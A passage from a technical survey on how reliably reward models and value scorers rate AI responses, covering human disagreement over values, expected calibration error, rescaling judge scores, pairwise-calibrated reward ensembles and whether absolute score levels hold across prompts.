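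The advice study is closer to what a selector has to do. Its 51 lay participants rated responses on three values that a classifier had judged relevant to the question and three that it had judged irrelevant. The irrelevant values averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 (no emphasis) to 6 (very strong emphasis), so participants evidently saw some of them in the advice. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary responses and 0.51 for responses written to favour particular values, which suggests that agreement improves when a response expresses its values clearly. Without a figure for how well the participants agreed with each other, it is impossible to say whether a correlation of 0.48 is poor or about as good as the task allows.

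The very low figures in *Whose Values?* come partly from how its researchers measured agreement. They checked whether two people ranked the 19 values in the same order for a single post, and most values in a post score zero. If one person sees only humility in it and another sees only tolerance, they agree that 17 values are absent, but their correlation is slightly negative. If neither sees any of the values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, and the researchers left these cases out. Zhang and colleagues instead took one value at a time and compared its ratings across many responses. We therefore can't tell how much harder one task is than the other by comparing 0.2 from the first method with 0.76 from the second.

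Comparisons between models and people within a single study are safer, but the results depend on whether the model is compared with individuals or with a group. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used posts from the same collection as *Whose Values?* and found that a language model's typical error against the average human rating was 1.45 points, while an individual annotator's was 1.74. Each person's ratings include quirks and slips, so a model with fewer of its own will land closer to the average even if it doesn't understand the posts better than people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same effect when either people or models were grouped. Language models generally agreed better with the majority of three human coders than with the coders individually, and a majority vote among language models agreed better with individual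 people than the average single model did.

### Error or a different idea of the value

If disagreement is only error, developers should average it out and judge a scorer against the majority. But people may mean different things by "care", in which case the majority's score for it will be wrong for some users, however accurately it is measured.

Some disagreement looks like individual slips. Chetvergov and colleagues had two people choose the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and an individual choice matched the reference label 78.1% of the time. Both people missed the label on 5.0% of texts, close to the roughly 4.8% expected if their mismatches were independent. If a few ambiguous texts had caused most of the mismatches, both people would have missed the label on the same text more often. The disagreement was therefore spread across the texts, as slips would be, though personal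 differences in how people understand the values could produce the same pattern.

*Whose Values?* has better evidence of real differences. All 1,079 participants completed training and passed a short test of whether they understood the values, but still disagreed. For the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", everyone saw concern for others and nobody saw tradition, but some saw a strong call for humility and others hardly any. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value helped to predict whether they would see it in a post, a link that random mistakes wouldn't produce. Caring was among the most disputed values but not among those eight, so people's own priorities don't explain every dispute.

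The same researchers measured how much a scorer improves by learning one person's view. Training GPT-4o on posts where people mostly agreed raised its correlation with individuals' ratings from 0.165 to 0.294. Adjusting the scores with each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it further, to 0.334. Most of the gain came from learning what people have in common, so the values have a shared meaning that a scorer can get wrong. The smaller gain from the calibration questions shows that some of the remaining disagreement is personal and predictable. More questions might reveal more of this personal disagreement, and having the same people re-rate the posts a few weeks later would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

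A developer can separate disagreements between scorers by cause in a similar way. If one scorer measures a value's presence and the other measures support for it, neither needs correcting, but the developer must choose the one that fits the selection rule. If the scorers use different definitions, giving them the same one should bring their scores closer. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be error.

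The right response for the user with the worried conscience could depend on what that user means by care. One user may think that going through the plan's faults is the most caring thing a friend can do, while another may think it unkind. Both could set the same target for care and need different responses. A selector could start to tell them apart by asking each to rate a few sample responses for care, but it could not do so from a target profile alone.

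## Whether the size of a score can be trusted

Suppose a selector prefers response C to response B for the user with the worried conscience, and gives that choice the number 0.8. The number could be a confidence, meaning that picks made at 0.8 are right eight times in ten. It could be a share, meaning that 80% of people would prefer C. Or, if the selector scored C on its own, it could be a level, which ought to mean the same for advice about a business plan as for a soup recipe.

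A response's score could represent the share of people who prefer it to another response, the selector's confidence that most people prefer it, or how good it is. If 55% of people prefer C to B and the selector has good evidence of this, the share is 0.55, but the confidence should be close to 1. C could still score low on how good it is, since it can beat B even when both give bad advice.

The size of a score matters when a system uses cutoffs or target profiles, or shows the user two responses whenever the choice is close. For example, the distance rule chose C for the user whose target is 0.7 for care, 0.6 for duty and 0.5 for fairness. If the scorer rated every response 0.3 too low on care, the order on care would stay the same and any weighted sum would still choose the same response, but the distance rule would switch to A.

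### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a selector's picks by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the fraction of picks that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (picks in group ÷ all picks) × |fraction right − average confidence|

If a selector makes ten picks at 80% confidence and gets six right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2. If it makes another ten at 60% confidence and again gets six right, that group has no gap, and the calibration error over all twenty picks is the average of the two gaps, 0.1.

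Researchers who know what share of people preferred each response can measure the average squared difference between the predicted share and the true one, which is a stricter test than expected calibration error. Suppose a judge predicts 80% for two pairs whose true shares are 100% and 60%. The expected calibration error is 0 because the true shares average 80%, but the average squared difference is 0.04.

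A selector can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, a selector that reports 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help with choosing between them.

### Right order, wrong size

Reward models more often get the order of responses right and the size of the scores wrong than the reverse. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same responses. But a lead of 0.85 becomes 8.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 70% to 99.98%.

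*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports a milder case of this in language models that judge chatbots. The study used data from LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Eight judge models scored answers from 55 chatbots on six criteria, including helpfulness, factuality and clarity, and the researchers averaged the six scores. Rankings built from the wins and losses the judges assigned correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but they exaggerated the distance between strong and weak chatbots.

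The sizes of the judges' scores were also wrong. For one judge, treating a one-point lead in the average score as a one-point lead in reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.14. Multiplying every lead by about 0.5, a number fitted to human votes, cut the error to 0.03. A one-point lead then meant a 62% chance of winning instead of 73%. When the researchers corrected all eight judges this way and built the ratings from the resulting probabilities, the average error in a chatbot's rating fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, though the order of the chatbots barely changed.

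*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate reward models were usually, but not always, better calibrated. The study used RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, and turned each set of four rewards into probabilities of being the best. The link between accuracy and calibration was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following exact instructions. The researchers suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so confidence can follow quality, while one small slip can make a maths answer completely wrong.

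Developers can also get low calibration errors by selecting for them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models that report a range for each reward instead of a single value. Their expected calibration error on RewardBench was below 0.1, but the researchers had already discarded any settings with an error above 0.05 on another dataset. The researchers attribute the limited benefit of larger models partly to overconfidence. The smaller models put most of their probabilities near 50%.

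### What Kaleido's probabilities track

Kaleido's relevance score is a probability. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 judgements on each of 700 values, rights and duties, and tested whether the score rose with the share of people who called the item relevant. This is a weaker test than checking whether a score of 0.7 means that 70% of people find the item relevant. The correlation was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. With 18 judgements per item, the measured shares can easily be off by ten percentage points, but this noise probably explains only a small part of the weak correlation unless the true shares hardly varied between items.

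Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove that the scores were calibrated, since scores of 0.98 and 0.99 could correspond to shares of 40% and 80%. The largest Kaleido model, with 11 billion parameters, had the lowest correlation. It also gave much more confident relevance scores than the others, and the researchers suspected that it was overconfident compared with human judgements. Overconfidence would distort Kaleido's verdicts, which use relevance scores as weights.

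The verdicts needed adjusting too. Sorensen and colleagues compared them with moral judgements in four datasets and noticed that Kaleido's predictions didn't fit the datasets' statistics. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that learned from labelled examples how to turn Kaleido's outputs into verdicts:

| Dataset | Neutral verdict possible? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Always giving the most common verdict |
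|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Yes | 64.4% | 69.3% | 63.1% |
| Social Chemistry | Yes | 48.2% | 63.0% | 46.7% |
| ETHICS | No | 77.9% | 78.0% | 51.6% |
| Moral Stories | No | 75.4% | 76.2% | 50.0% |

The large gains came on the two datasets that allow a neutral verdict, which suggests that Kaleido's errors were mainly about when to give one. The cycling example has the same problem, since "either" has the highest total, 1.81, and a three-way verdict would be neutral even though support is nearly twice opposition. Kaleido evidently had useful information that its verdict rule didn't use. But higher accuracy after the refit doesn't show that the probabilities now match real frequencies.

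Sorensen and colleagues measured the evenness of Kaleido's totals, the warning sign for hard choices, as entropy:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each verdict. Entropy is 0 when one verdict has all the probability, and 1.10 when three verdicts share it equally. One test used 687 moral scenarios of low ambiguity and 680 of high ambiguity. Another compared social norms that at least 99% of people would probably accept with norms that probably fewer than half would accept. The warning sign worked in both tests, although nobody had trained Kaleido to find such cases.

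Leaving out the norms in between made the second test easier. Entropy can also mislead in a single case. Rescaling the totals in the cycling example to add up to 1 gives an entropy of 1.04, close to the maximum, although few people object to cycling to work. The example covers only four considerations, but it shows that a large total for "either" can look like disagreement. A developer could reasonably use high entropy as a reason to ask the user a question, but not as an estimate of how many people would object.

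### The share of people who would agree

A standard reward model's Bradley-Terry probability can be read as the share of people who prefer one response to another, but in real models the score gaps often don't reflect how much people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a group of reward models, each with a weight that counts toward whichever response it scores higher. If the models that score response A higher have a combined weight of 0.7, the group predicts that 70% of people prefer A.

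The group is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the real shares. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and true shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. A group is "ε-pairwise calibrated" if this error is at most ε. In the earlier example with seventy raters for A and thirty for B, a single model that votes for A predicts that 100% of raters prefer A, which gives an error of 0.3², or 0.09. Two models with opposite votes, weighted 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, have no error.

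A group of models with one for every person would be perfectly calibrated but too large to build. Halpern and colleagues proved that a group whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always enough. Opinion polls work for a similar reason. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 people chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 0.25/25, or 0.01, however large the population.

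Finding a perfect group is much harder. Even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every share, no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which would mean that many notoriously hard problems have fast solutions. However, a developer can provably remove extreme models, which disagree with the population unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. A group can therefore represent disagreement without including every extreme view.

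The researchers trained up to eight models one after another on each of four datasets, fitting each new model to the error that the earlier ones had left. The gains levelled off at about six models, but in many cases groups of two to four had a lower error than any single model could achieve by putting its whole vote on one response. The error limit for single models doesn't apply to a Bradley-Terry model that outputs a share such as 70%, so the result doesn't prove that a developer needs several models. The target shares are also rough, because an average of only 3.5 to 7.6 people judged each pair on three of the datasets, and scores from AI models replaced human judgments on the fourth.

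Scores can match the share of people who prefer each response in every pair without showing how many people would put each response first. Suppose half the population ranks the responses A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and nobody's favourite is C. If all six possible rankings were equally common, every pair would still split 50 to 50, but C would be the favourite of a third of the population. Thies and colleagues proved more generally that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on whole rankings. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers would have to ask people to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best of several.

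Another approach trains a judge to state the share directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, had language models read two responses and write the probability that people would prefer the second. In the most successful version, each training pair came with a single vote, y, which was 1 if the voter preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. A judge that wrote the probability p received a reward of

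1 − (p − y)²

Under this rule, a judge gets its highest average score by reporting its actual estimate. If 70% of voters prefer the second response, a judge that writes 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for a judge that writes 1.

The table compares this training with two methods that use less compute, on 1,000 test prompts. One asks an untrained judge to reason and then state a probability. The other takes the probabilities that the untrained model assigns to its two possible verdicts and rescales them with one fitted number.

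| Judge | Method | Squared error | Expected calibration error | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | Asked for a probability | 0.107 | 0.087 | 78.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Trained | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Asked for a probability | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Rescaled | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
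| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Trained | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |

Training helped Qwen on every measure. For Gemma, it made the judge better at predicting the majority vote and the vote share for each pair, but rescaling gave a slightly lower expected calibration error with far fewer resources. Training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each also worked better than a different kind of training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect more prompts than more votes per prompt.

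Gemini 2.5 Flash cast all of these votes while playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict how a simulated population would split. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs that three human experts had compared. The trained Gemma agreed with the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This test measures accuracy, but it doesn't show whether 70% of real people agree when the judge predicts that 70% will.

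### Levels that hold across prompts

A cutoff for declining to answer works only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't require this, but *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the absolute scores are informative anyway.

The researchers took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Six reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and for each model the researchers kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. Three of the models had learned from comparisons. The other three were attribute-head models trained on ratings, and the researchers used only their helpfulness scores.

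The responses kept had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. A random selection would average 2.83, and the best possible selection 3.73. The researchers then removed each prompt's level by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This can't change which response wins for any prompt, so best-of-n would make the same choices as before. But it changed which responses made the top 30%, and their average rating fell for all six models:

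| Model | Trained on | Kept responses replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen 3 | Comparisons | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 | Comparisons | 50% | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 38% | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

The levels therefore carried information about which prompts had better responses. Surprisingly, the two largest losses were for comparison-trained models, which learned useful levels even though nothing in their training formula fixes the level. Two general-purpose judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also chose worse responses once the researchers removed the level.

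The scores' absolute levels were still unreliable. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept 26% to 35% in the other half, which is tolerable. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the same cutoff kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. People's ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. Developers can use raw scores to filter training data, but if they use a cutoff to decide when to decline to answer, they need to reset it for each new kind of prompt.

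Developers can also train models to produce useful score levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to predict which of a prompt's responses were better, and trained some of them to match the average human rating for the prompt as well. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that matched the average kept responses rated 0.12 points higher than those the other models kept, but ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Ranking responses to one prompt and comparing responses across prompts are partly separate skills, and accuracy on one is a poor guide to the other.

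Conversely, a judge can do well across prompts but choose poorly among responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a judge whose scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Much of that correlation came from recognising which prompts had good responses in general. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores to 67% of pairs. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. In a separate test with two responses, having the judge compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%.

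Some newer reward models learn levels from the start. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 186,000 examples of how people reacted to a chatbot's answer in their next message. A language model sorted the reactions into four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). WildReward estimates the probability that a response belongs above each of the first three levels. Its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, which equals the average level weighted by probability. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 2.7.

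Peng and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.028 for WildReward and 0.088 for ArmoRM on the same benchmark of paired responses. These figures measure error in the models' confidence in picking the better response, after a correction fitted on half the data, so they don't show that the raw scores are calibrated. To test score levels, the researchers used 948 conversations and checked how often a response that one user had liked scored higher than one that another user had disliked. WildReward did much better than the comparison-trained models, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from nearly the same process as its training labels. In *Poolwise*, the responses it kept had an average human rating of 3.24, no better than those kept by the other models.

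User satisfaction is also a questionable measure of moral advice. Peng and colleagues found that people often reacted badly when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. They corrected only 572 labels based on such reactions, but without the corrections, the accuracy of a smaller version of WildReward fell from 90% to 29% on prompts where it should prefer a refusal. A user might similarly dislike response B because it is honest.

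*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests score levels more directly, by sorting responses into bad, normal and good. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 0.27 for a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, 0.11 for a reward model trained to predict a probability for each quality rating, and 0.05 for an improved version. With only three tiers, the test shows whether a model recognises a good response, but not whether a score of 0.7 for care differs meaningfully from 0.6.

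### From scores on each value to one choice

Even if a scorer is calibrated on every value, a selector's confidence in its final choice could still be wrong. Suppose the scorer correctly estimates a 70% chance that a reader will find a response caring and a 70% chance that the reader will find it honest. Under a floor rule that requires both, the response has a 49% chance of passing if the two judgements are independent. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the judgements are related.

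Choosing between responses can also make the scores less well calibrated. Suppose the scorer gives equal numbers of warm and blunt responses a 70% chance of being caring. Readers find 80% of the warm ones and 60% of the blunt ones caring, so the scorer is right on average. But a rule that also requires a high score for duty may keep mostly blunt responses, for which 70% is too high. Thies and colleagues illustrate the problem with weather forecasts. If two kinds of day both get a 30% chance of rain, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts look calibrated only when both kinds are counted together.

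Accurate value scores also leave out people's priorities. Even if everyone agrees that response A is more caring and response B more honest, the share who would choose A depends on how many put care first, which scores for care and honesty don't measure. The combined result therefore needs its own check against people's choices. Kargi and Salinas had to rescale the average of their six criteria, and Kaleido's verdicts improved after a refit.

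One way to bring in priorities is to predict the choices of people whose values fit the same written description. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained models called decoders to predict a person's ratings from such a description. In a test of whether the predictions changed in a common-sense way when the description did, accuracy was 80% to 96%, depending on the dataset. The paper also plots the decoders' calibration, which matters because a prediction of 70% could reflect either the model's limitations or real disagreement among people with the same values. With a calibrated decoder, a developer could start to separate the two. If people who value honesty between friends really split 70 to 30 over B and C, a longer description might help, but a better scorer wouldn't.

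The closest comparisons of the two kinds of scorer on the same data are by Peng and colleagues and by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. Both use attribute-head models that score qualities such as helpfulness, so their results may not apply to care, duty or fairness. A test that asks people which of responses A, B and C they would want to receive could also ask them to rate each response on those three values. Researchers could then use the ratings to check the calibration of the value scores, and the choices to check the calibration of each selector's confidence in its pick.
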